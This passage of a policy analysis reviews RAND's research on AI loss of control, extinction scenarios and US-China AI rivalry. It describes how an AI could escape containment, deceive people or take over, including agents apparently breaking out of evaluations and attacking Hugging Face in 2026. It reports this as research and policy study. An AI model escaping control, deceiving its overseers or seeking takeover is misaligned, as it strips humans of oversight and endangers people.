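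Vermeer's team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. They assumed that a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave about 8,000, although survivors scattered over several continents might never find one another. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone exposed. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. The team could not say whether this was likely, but said it "cannot rule out the possibility".

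The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This was the strongest case the team found, and the report calls it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But the report also says that AI's role is unclear, so people might be able to do it without AI.

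Considering the scenarios separately probably makes extinction look harder than it would be. The researchers acknowledged that a capable enemy might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

In every scenario, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
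- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They thought somebody might plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, because developers are already trying to make their systems more autonomous and have seen models that are capable of scheming. In all three scenarios, though, the AI would have to pursue extinction deliberately and overcome a long series of obstacles.

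Vermeer advised reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would be worth doing even if AI turned out to be harmless. He also supported research on AI safety, but he rejected a halt to AI development, arguing that it makes sense only for people who do not care much about AI's benefits. Here he overlooks that somebody could value the benefits highly and still accept a delay of some years for a better chance of enjoying them.

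### Too speculative or too reassuring

The sharpest criticism was that the study understated the danger. A month later, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that Vermeer's team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. The researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves, so if three people cannot think of a way to kill everyone, that is only weak evidence that no way exists.

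The Observatory's larger objection was that an AI could take over without killing everyone. In 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and forced the country to surrender. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate people through the media or pay them to work for it. Once in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time.

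The Rotterdam figure exaggerates how easily a population gives in, since the German army had already fought its way into the country when the bombs fell. But the argument does weaken one of the four requirements, that an AI be able to operate without people to maintain it. An AI that has conquered people without killing them can make them maintain its machines until it has something to replace them. The need for human maintenance was the obstacle Vermeer's team relied on most in the pandemic scenario, and it matters much less to an AI that conquers people first than to one that starts by releasing a virus.

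A reader who commented on the Observatory's article partly defended RAND, writing that the researchers had deliberately chosen a narrow question and that critics ought to offer a concrete method the study had missed. The answer was that losing control makes every method easier. Vermeer and his co-authors are not known to have replied to the Observatory directly, but Vermeer's own article explains the narrow scope. He wanted to take extinction literally, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough". This is a reasonable defence of the research. It is a less reasonable defence of the advice against a halt, because a government would have reason to prevent an AI takeover even if everybody survived it.

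The Observatory conceded that the full report expresses more concern than Vermeer's article. It noted that the researchers took seriously the possibilities that an AI could deceive leaders into a nuclear strike or gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. It also agreed with their decision to study an AI's capabilities rather than its possible intentions.

Other critics think that research on extinction gives too much weight to speculation. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, a July 2025 article that is not specifically about RAND, argues that more urgent harms from AI should come first. Press coverage of the RAND study lends some support to the concern about speculation. The Sociable described the work as wargames and "simulations", terms that suggest an experiment, although the study consisted of three researchers analysing scenarios on paper.

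Vermeer's article offers two answers to this kind of complaint. His team began as sceptics and investigated whether the fear had any physical basis, which is a better response to speculation than ignoring it. He also argued that measures to reduce the risk of extinction reduce smaller, more certain harms too. This is true of safety research and pandemic surveillance, but it makes the extinction study less important to the advice, since officials could have accepted all his recommendations without it.

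### Fighting an AI that has already escaped

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025) defined a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss of control. Many such events would be minor, but Vermeer considered only an AI that was already spreading around the world and putting both humanity and the continuity of the US government in imminent danger.

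He told Vox that people discussing such a crisis "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". The paper examines three options that the United States might in theory carry out quickly and alone.

| Option | Intended effect | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | Electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics and power grids that the AI needs | Uncertain damage to protected hardware; ruined infrastructure; possible nuclear retaliation |
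| A worldwide internet shutdown | The AI can no longer spread or coordinate so easily | The internet has many routes and operators; essential services fail; the AI survives on the machines it has reached |
| Specialised AI sent against the rogue one | It uses up the computing power that the AI wants, or finds and deletes it | Nobody has built such a tool; it might be too weak or escape control itself |

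The nuclear option shows how extreme the choices are. Vermeer estimated that strong electromagnetic pulses over a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions, spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. Ordinary buildings might shield much of the equipment inside. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover while people still lacked the electricity and computers they needed to resist it.

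Vermeer thought specialised AI more promising, partly because its operators could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But the specialised AI might need so much freedom to win that humans could lose control of it too. He suggested that these methods could support one another. For example, shutting down the internet could stop the rogue AI from returning after another system had removed it.

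He concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable. He argued that governments should plan with their partners before a crisis, because American action alone would probably fail, but that their priority should be preventing one. He mentioned several means of prevention, including alignment research, AI systems that act as guardrails for other AI, and shutting down development, but did not compare them.

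This is in tension with his earlier argument against a halt. If nobody has a dependable way to stop a rogue AI, it is riskier to wait for clear evidence that one is coming before halting. The November paper removes one of the more reassuring reasons for accepting his earlier advice, though it does not withdraw that advice.

The paper is also good evidence that the change of president did not end this work. Its reference list shows that Vermeer consulted websites between June and October 2025, so he did at least part of the research under Trump. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI initiated the research itself, without a commission from any agency, and Open Philanthropy was among the donors.

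### Planning for the emergency

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND Europe asked whether governments and companies would notice a loss of control in time and know how to respond. They thought such incidents were becoming more plausible because researchers had already seen early signs of deception, self-preservation and self-copying in advanced models.

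Detection was the first weakness they found. Experts do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Nobody can fully monitor open models, because anyone can modify them.

Even a clear warning might not lead to action. Companies' safety frameworks handle growing risks in different ways, and none specifies when an incident should be treated as an emergency. Containment might also come too late if an AI had already gained control of significant resources. Firewalls and malware detection are necessary, but Somani and colleagues doubted that they would be enough.

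Some of Somani and colleagues' recommendations would have fit US policy in 2023. They advised governments to consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents, to track computing resources, and to protect employees of AI companies who report problems. They wanted developers to agree on when to raise the alarm, rehearse their response and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. RAND published this on 30 July 2025, one week after Trump's AI Action Plan, so some of its researchers were still open to mandatory reporting. But the proposal addressed governments in general and may have been easier to make from Europe.

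RAND's American researchers were rehearsing the same emergency in the "Day After AGI" exercises, where the Robot Insurgency scenario centered on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. Boudreaux helped write the report on the scenario, a year after saying that sudden events were not his main concern.

According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another RAND paper aims to "design practical safeguards" for American infrastructure against a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The post argues that such defences, if they worked, would also protect against a company or hostile state that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. A defence official could therefore pay for them without deciding whether AI is likely to rebel.

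### Where the subject belongs at RAND

The web page for RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) lists the center's eight research areas, but read alone it gives a misleading impression of RAND's work on loss of control. The rogue AI paper and the Robot Insurgency exercise came from the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, and the emergency planning report came from RAND Europe. Some of CAST's own work, such as the Canary project and its research on AI hacking, is also relevant to loss of control, though CAST describes it in other terms.

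There is little sign that CAST's predecessors ever had a team devoted to loss of control, so it would be wrong to conclude that the subject moved out of CAST. In 2024 it appeared in a panel discussion, a chapter of a study for the Department of Homeland Security and a journal article. By the end of 2025 it had several publications of its own. Loss of control remained a small subject at RAND compared with biology or chips, but it did not shrink after the change of administration.

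RAND's research on loss of control largely shifted to emergency planning. Alstott had wanted the government to examine models during training and hold back the dangerous ones, whereas most of the 2025 work covers what to do once something has gone wrong. Both Vermeer and Somani's team insisted that prevention matters, and Somani's team made detailed proposals for it, but neither called for a regulator with the power to stop a release. RAND also has little research on alignment. That may have nothing to do with politics, since RAND is mainly a policy organisation and AI developers do much of this research.

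### After the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real computer systems (Verma, 2026, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*). *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, drew wide attention. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had warned that the world relied too heavily on developers' own tests to detect a loss of control, but they had not anticipated that agents would escape during those tests. Verma argues that developers moved quickly to contain their agents afterwards, but that the ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what AI can do.

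In his July interview, Sella Nevo of CAST mentioned one such hack only as an example of the growing threat from cyberattacks, and did not discuss why the model had acted as it did. One remark is weak evidence of how RAND as a whole responded, but it fits CAST's tendency to treat dangerous AI behaviour as a security problem.

The public argument was much less restrained. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, higher than the range Vermeer had quoted for the rest of the century.

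Vermeer's four requirements are more useful here than either number. An agent that breaks into another company's computers has shown some ability to reach systems it was not supposed to, which is a step towards the second requirement. It has not shown a goal of killing anyone, or an ability to keep power stations and chip factories running without people. The incidents make a loss of control look considerably more likely than it did in 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction.

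Officials had to respond without the plans that RAND Europe had recommended. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that members of Congress had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

RAND Europe had found similar gaps just before the incidents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France responded to an imaginary crisis in three separate sessions. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, helped develop the exercises. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a model from a government-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players spent time debating whether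 they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk. In the second stage, an equally capable rival model with few safeguards became freely available, so pressure on the first developer no longer helped much.

In this scenario the AI does what criminals tell it to, so it is not a loss of control. The preparations Shamir and colleagues describe would still help in a loss of control. Thresholds agreed in advance, independent testers and quick contact with allies are useful whether a criminal or the model itself is behind an attack, and a government may not know which for some time.

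Two other RAND publications from 2026 suggest how its researchers now present such measures to American readers. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy, because countries are building advanced AI and increasingly autonomous agents into complicated systems. This justifies an older safety concern in new terms that the Trump administration could accept.

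*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests that decision-makers concentrate on promising measures that can go ahead "without federal government involvement". In the near term, these might include well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers. Alstott had asked Congress for a safe harbour three years earlier. RAND's researchers still recommended legal protection for people who find dangers in AI, but no longer counted on the federal government to provide it.

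## Rivalry and cooperation with China over advanced AI

RAND's researchers mostly did not adopt the Action Plan's view of AI as a race that the United States must win. They accepted that America should stay ahead of China, or at least avoid falling far behind, but many of their papers in 2025 and 2026 treat the race itself as a hazard, and several discuss what the two governments could do about it together.

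### Where American and Chinese interests overlap

On 4 August 2025, twelve days after the plan appeared, RAND published a paper by Michael Chase and William Marcellino on US-China relations and AGI. They asked whether each of Mitre and Predd's five problems pushes Washington and Beijing towards conflict, competition or cooperation. Longterm Wiki's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* includes the paper's opening.

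Chase and Marcellino trace the rivalry mainly to wonder weapons and shifts in national power. AGI might overwhelm a country's intelligence systems, cyber defences and sources of information, so each government has reason to fear that the other will get it first. Chase and Marcellino see a shared interest in dealing with two dangers that neither country can manage alone: terrorists using AGI to develop new weapons, and autonomous agents setting off a crisis. An American safeguard, for example, does little good if a terrorist can use a Chinese model. Both governments also want to avoid a war that starts from a misunderstanding.

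In practice, the problems are harder to separate. A government that explains how it keeps its AI under control may also reveal to its rival how capable that AI is. Talks about avoiding war also have to cover wonder weapons, the subject on which the two sides have the most to hide.

Chase and Marcellino suggested starting small, with expert working groups, gradual confidence-building measures and "Track 1.5" dialogues, which bring officials together with outside experts. According to *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a RAND newsletter about the paper, they thought that cooperation would require "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" and that the groundwork was urgent. None of these talks would commit either country to slow down. The White House could therefore have taken the advice without giving up its race with China, although the stated aim was to prevent a war rather than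 to help the United States win.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Five months earlier, RAND's researchers had objected to a more aggressive way of managing the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence for the years before superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI.

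Hendrycks and colleagues called this deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or, at the extreme, by destroying data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try. The strategy also included measures to keep AI from terrorists and to strengthen American competitiveness.

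Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published RAND's response on 13 March, while the administration was still collecting comments for its Action Plan. Michael Mazarr repeated their main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*:

- Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
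- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack.
- A country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could then block the attack, so the threat might encourage it to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The objection about targets is weaker against covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues also had in mind, because hackers can corrupt a training run without anyone bombing hundreds of buildings. But judging when to act is still a problem, and secret sabotage may be the hardest kind to use as a deterrent, since the victim may not know who did it or why.

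Mazarr also thought the comparison with the Cold War was backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first. MAIM depends on both sides always being ready to strike first.

His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its society and its AI industry harder to damage, in the industry's case by hiding, dispersing and hardening facilities.

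This strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If it does, no single moment would give one country absolute power or make the other desperate enough to attack. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts, by most accounts, also see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. The abilities of Anthropic's Mythos were uneven, as he would expect, but its skill at hacking came suddenly enough to alarm officials, which doesn't fit his gradual view. A few more such surprises would make his promises of restraint harder to keep.

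### Two games about the race

Two RAND studies used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to examine why the United States and China are racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a single-round game between the two countries. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but self-interest leads them to sabotage each other, a result called the dominant equilibrium.

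The author then added wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which made the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheats later. That threat is much weaker if one round might settle the contest permanently. The model supports Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other, but offers little support for their hope that this temptation will keep everyone calm.

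The other study, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which RAND publicised that December, applies the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle RAND developed in the 1950s. In the study, each government can hurry, for fear that the other will get a decisive lead, or decide that the dangers of hurrying outweigh the value of being first.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the dangers change the game. In this example, each country that races also creates a risk of disaster that lowers both countries' scores by 1.5 points.

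| What the two countries do | Payoff without the shared danger | Payoff with the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races and the other slows down | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −1.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

Without the danger, a country does better by racing whether the other slows down (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). With the danger, it does better by slowing down if the other slows down (3 rather than 2.5), but it still does better by racing if the other races (−1 rather than −1.5). The two countries can then settle into either both slowing down or both racing, and each government will slow down only if it is confident that the other will too.

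This helps explain why RAND found that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the countries can coordinate, based on "common knowledge of the global risks" of moving towards AGI. For the knowledge to be common, American officials must know that Chinese officials see the danger, and that Chinese officials know the Americans see it too. Meetings of the kind Chase and Marcellino proposed could help create this common knowledge. RAND acknowledges that the study's model leaves out much of the real race, presumably including the companies that run most of it.

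### Whether racing is the main danger

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects five papers in which Kreps, Brundage and colleagues debate the race. RAND commissioned the papers with Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors, including Mitre and Predd, did not impose a definition of AGI.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argued that a faster race might be safer. In her view, countries miscalculate because they are uncertain about one another, so the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because nobody knows how close a rival is to building it. She compared this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once it arrives, AGI might reduce the uncertainty by simulating how a blockade or sanctions would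 look to the other side. Governments and companies would run their own simulations, using some shared methods.

Kreps assumed there would be enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress through published test results or signs of computing use. Most of her argument depends on this assumption, and she conceded that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She also cited the Action Plan's support for open models as a help to transparency, which makes her the contributor to the collection most comfortable with the administration's approach. However, outsiders can examine an open model without learning anything about a better one that its developer may be keeping back.

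Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view. He argued that competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety, and that this had already begun. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes delayed a model's release for many months. Brundage accepted that better testing methods explain part of the change.

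He feared four kinds of crisis: a war that automated systems escalate before people can intervene, a pre-emptive attack on a country about to gain an AI advantage, a terrorist attack aided by AI, and a loss of control over AI. To avoid them he wanted common safety and security standards, a way to check compliance, and rewards and penalties. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so if inspectors found that a country's declared projects accounted for nearly all of its computing power, they would know that little was left for a secret one.

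Brundage thought the two rivals might benefit from each other's security, much as each would prefer the other to have firm control of its nuclear weapons. The penalties he described for breaking the rules ranged from withholding chips to, in an extreme case, threatening military action. He distinguished this from pre-emptive war because the attackers would be enforcing a known standard. A country that had agreed to the standard would find that distinction much more reassuring than one that had not.

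Kreps and Brundage also had very different timetables. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and dangerous wait. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable there is hardly any wait to shorten, and the problem is too little time to agree on standards. AI's progress since they wrote has been closer to his forecast.

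James Fearon, another political scientist, doubted that winning the race would bring the military advantage both sides imagine. Nuclear weapons already let a weaker country destroy some of a stronger one's cities, and he could not see how AGI would reliably remove that threat. A country could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks to keep out an AI hacker. If AGI gave a country a perfect missile defence, its enemies could smuggle in small bombs, as criminals smuggle drugs. A general could choose a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result. A country attacking a nuclear rival would also have to get a vast number of things right at once, without having tested the whole plan.

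Fearon applied this to the list RAND had presented to the Senate. He thought wonder weapons and shifts in national power were too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He wanted more attention given to nonexperts with dangerous weapons and, to some extent, to instability. He said he had no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. RAND therefore published a strong challenge to its own researchers' best-known framework within seven months. Fearon also warned that small groups could use AGI for "mass subversion", campaigns that destroy trust in government and society. This is close to disinformation, a term that had become politically awkward.

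Karl Mueller of RAND pointed out that war could follow even if Fearon is right, because leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a decisive weapon might attack. Mueller considered three ways to prevent such an attack: protecting AI facilities so that it would fail, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance or shared technology to make peace more attractive. Threatening retaliation works badly against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

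Protection also has a drawback, which Kreps's paper helps make clear. Mueller's measures include concealing AI facilities, as Mazarr's later did. Concealment makes an attack harder, but it also leaves the other government unsure what is inside. RAND's researchers have not shown how a country could hide enough to be safe while still revealing enough for its rival to trust it.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe thought traditional arms control would fail because civilian and military AI are often the same. An inspector would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They proposed an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to gain government customers and avoid being shut out of rich markets. The editors of Kreps and colleagues noted that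 this replaces an intractable technical problem with a difficult political one.

### Six ways AI could cause a war

In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak examined the danger of war more broadly and found it smaller than much of this debate implies. Its title, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, gives the conclusion. RAND lists the six ways in its newsletter:

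- AI makes one country so much stronger that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- A country attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
- AI lowers the human and material cost of war, so leaders are readier to fight.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a foreign conflict to distract their people.
- A military AI does something unintended, through an accident or a loss of control, and sets off a crisis.
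- AI advisers give leaders wrong or excessively hawkish advice.

Burdette and colleagues thought that none of these was likely to directly trigger a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures add further protection.

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest of these reasons because Fearon's analysis supports it and it does not depend on anyone behaving well. Human oversight is a weaker reason. Brundage expected militaries to give it up gradually because the slower side in an automated war would lose. The word "directly" also allows for AI worsening a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan.

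Mitre had testified to the Senate about wonder weapons and instability earlier the same year. His testimony was consistent with the article, since one can plan for a danger while thinking it unlikely. But an official who heard only the testimony would probably have been more frightened than one who read the article. The article also gave the administration less reason to hurry, when fear of China was an easy way to get its attention.

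### Choosing which race to run

RAND came closest to the administration's language in its work on national strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, published in November, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) described AI as a "potent new sorting mechanism in geopolitics" that could raise productivity, growth and national power. They accepted that the steps in the Action Plan were needed to preserve American advantages, but argued that the country also needed a plan that went beyond AI technology, and that few people were working on one.

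They compared six model strategies. ChatGPT's summary of them in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era* is a weak source for details but gives an idea of the range. According to the summary, each strategy has a different aim: technological leadership, rapid use of AI at home, control of the world's AI networks, safety and alignment, benefits for Americans, or benefits for the rest of the world. The safety strategy would include licences for models, which the June 2026 order expressly did not authorise.

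The first three aims fit the Action Plan easily. The other three would give the government reasons to act even if China had no AI at all. Mazarr and Agachi recommended some "no-regret" steps that would be useful under any of the six aims, rather than choosing one. This kept regulation among the options without asking the Trump administration to adopt it, as did RAND's four approaches to securing model weights.

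Other RAND publications still described the contest as a race but defined winning differently. In July 2025, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Colin Kahl and Mitre divided the contest with China into five races. In September, RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticised national security specialists for treating AI as a sprint to be first with AGI. It instead described a marathon, won by the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy. A July 2026 RAND paper drew on an existing description of the contest as a pentathlon of five races, and argued that AI's value will depend on how much of its benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

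Competition with China is less likely to lead to war if it is a marathon to adopt AI rather than a sprint. A country has no need to bomb a rival's data centres when the rival's hospitals and factories adopt AI faster, and both countries can succeed. Treating the competition as a marathon also gives safety a place in a competitive strategy, since frequent accidents would slow adoption. A reader who opposes any contest with China would still find these papers only partly reassuring.

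### Whether talk of security feeds the race

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes that broader criticism, describing a "zero-sum, winner-takes-all" way of thinking that has taken hold of policymakers and most think tanks in Washington. It warns that this thinking raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan. The mechanism is the one Mitre described as instability. When American experts discuss AGI as a source of decisive weapons, Chinese officials can read them, conclude that America is seeking such weapons, and speed up their own work. American officials then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they were right.

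This criticism is mostly unfair as a description of RAND's conclusions. Its researchers rejected threats of sabotage, recommended talks with China and published Fearon's case against an arms race. Frelinger and Mueller explicitly declined to offer a plan for winning. The criticism applies better to RAND's vocabulary. "Wonder weapons" was the phrase that newspapers and senators noticed in 2025, and Mitre had advised the armed forces to look for ways to build such a weapon.

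RAND's authors have answered this sort of criticism only indirectly. In an interview with The Trajectory, *Competitive and Cooperative Dynamics of AGI*, Predd said that progress was outpacing the ability to govern it. On this view, silence would not stop the race and would leave governments less able to control it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd and colleagues tried to move a polarised argument towards practical plans. RAND's *Stability* page, which describes research by the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, lists preventing great-power conflict over advanced AI as an aim.

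The prisoner's dilemma study suggests a better answer than any of these. The two governments will not slow down together unless each knows that the other also sees the danger, so somebody has to discuss AGI publicly as a security problem. The choice of danger to stress matters, because warnings about terrorists or runaway AI describe a threat to both countries, while warnings about a decisive weapon give each a reason to build it first. RAND's researchers have issued both kinds of warning, often in the same paper.

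Official contacts have since moved some way towards what Chase and Marcellino wanted. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that China and the United States have announced the resumption of their government dialogue on AI. The centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and the two institutions have published three reports on how each country defines its AI terms.

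## What survived, what faded, and how far the administration explains it

RAND's researchers worried about much the same dangers after January 2025 as before, but they proposed different remedies. Those working in the United States called less often for binding rules for AI companies and more often for measures that a government could carry out or pay for itself. They also put more emphasis on American strength, although RAND's president had been presenting AI as a national security problem since early 2023.

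### The seven subjects compared

Below, a subject is "kept" if the hazard, remedy and justification all stayed much the same, and "reframed" if researchers mainly changed the justification. It "moved" if they kept the hazard but proposed a different remedy, usually one for someone else to carry out, and "faded" if the proposal largely dropped out of their American work.

| Subject | Hazard | Remedy | Justification | Verdict |
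|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Before: AI-assisted weapons and uncontrolled AI. After: the same | Before: compulsory reports, independent assessment, power to stop a release. After: compulsory reports as one option among several | Before: public safety and national defence. After: mainly security | Faded |
| AGI | Before: misuse and misalignment. After: also decisive weapons, shifts in power and instability | Before: duties on developers. After: government planning and crisis exercises | Before: safety and national security. After: mainly national security | Moved |
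| Model weights | Before: theft. After: theft and sabotage | Before: security levels and a legal duty to protect weights. After: the same levels, and secure data centres built with government help | Before: misuse of stolen models. After: misuse and the loss of a national asset | Partly reframed |
| Biological weapons | Before: a possible danger, with no measurable help from chatbots. After: a growing danger | Before: DNA screening, model tests, regulation. After: DNA screening, model tests, filters, preparation for outbreaks | Public safety and national security throughout | Kept, with some remedies moved |
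| Computing power | Before: dangerous models in the wrong hands. After: a shrinking lead over China, and too little electricity | Before: export controls and domestic reporting. After: export controls, renting chips, a bigger grid | Before: safety and security. After: the American lead | Reframed; electricity is new |
| Loss of control | AI that people cannot stop, throughout | Before: examine models and hold back dangerous ones. After: emergency plans and containment | Before: public safety. After: public safety and national resilience | Moved |
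| Rivalry with China | Before: losing the American lead. After: losing it, or starting a war by racing | Before: chip controls and better intelligence. After: also talks and resilience | National security throughout | Kept and widened |

These verdicts are rough, partly because the evidence from the two periods is of different types. Much of the earlier material is congressional testimony by Alstott and Matheny, who had reason to propose laws to that audience. Much of the later material comes from research papers, which more often set out options. Some of the apparent softening may therefore reflect the difference between testimony and research papers.

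A count of publications by theme would not depend on which papers attracted attention, but RAND's public lists are a poor basis for one. RAND's *All Publications*, a catalogue from its National Security Research Division, gives no dates, and most of the frontier AI work belongs to another division. Of the first 100 titles, ten name AI or language models. None of the ten is about loss of control, and two are about buying generative AI for the Defense Department's influence activities. Counting by title misses papers that discuss AI without naming it in their titles, and it gives a database of Chinese AI exports the same weight as a major study. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* gives dates but has only 25 entries.

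Publications are easier to date in a smaller sample, such as RAND's publication list for the researcher Edward Geist. It includes *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* for 2025 and *The Ecology of AI Risk* for 2026, alongside papers on future warfare and a long war with China. So RAND still accepted the terms "AI risk" and "AI governance" in titles.

RAND's choice of what to promote suggests a bigger shift. A RAND newsletter from late 2025 featured two studies on biological threats, one on electricity and one on whether AI will cause wars. A year later, the four items on RAND's page *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* were a strategy for superintelligence, a wargame about a US-China conflict, a comparison of how well the two countries spread technology, and an interview on biosecurity. Rivalry or war between states was the subject of one item in the first set and three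 in the second. However, eight items chosen by editors cannot establish a trend, and both sets date from after the change of president.

### What Matheny told the Senate in 2023

Matheny's first testimony on AI, on 8 March 2023, had both "National Security" and "Competitiveness" in its title. Biden was president and would not issue his executive order on AI for almost eight months. Matheny warned the homeland security committee of "novel cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation attacks, and the design of advanced biological weapons". He said China aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and that China and Russia were both pursuing military AI.

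He also explained why AI was hard for security officials to handle. Companies outside the national security system were driving the technology and moving faster than agencies could reorganise. Most of the people able to assess it worked in the private sector. AI also left few of the usual traces that help intelligence analysts tell harmless use from hostile use, or an accident from an attack.

Most of his eight recommendations would fit in a Trump administration document. He wanted officials to follow AI's effects on cyberattack and defence, track high-performance computing hardware, and collect more intelligence on foreign developers. He also called for short government appointments for private experts and more spending on biosecurity and biodefence.

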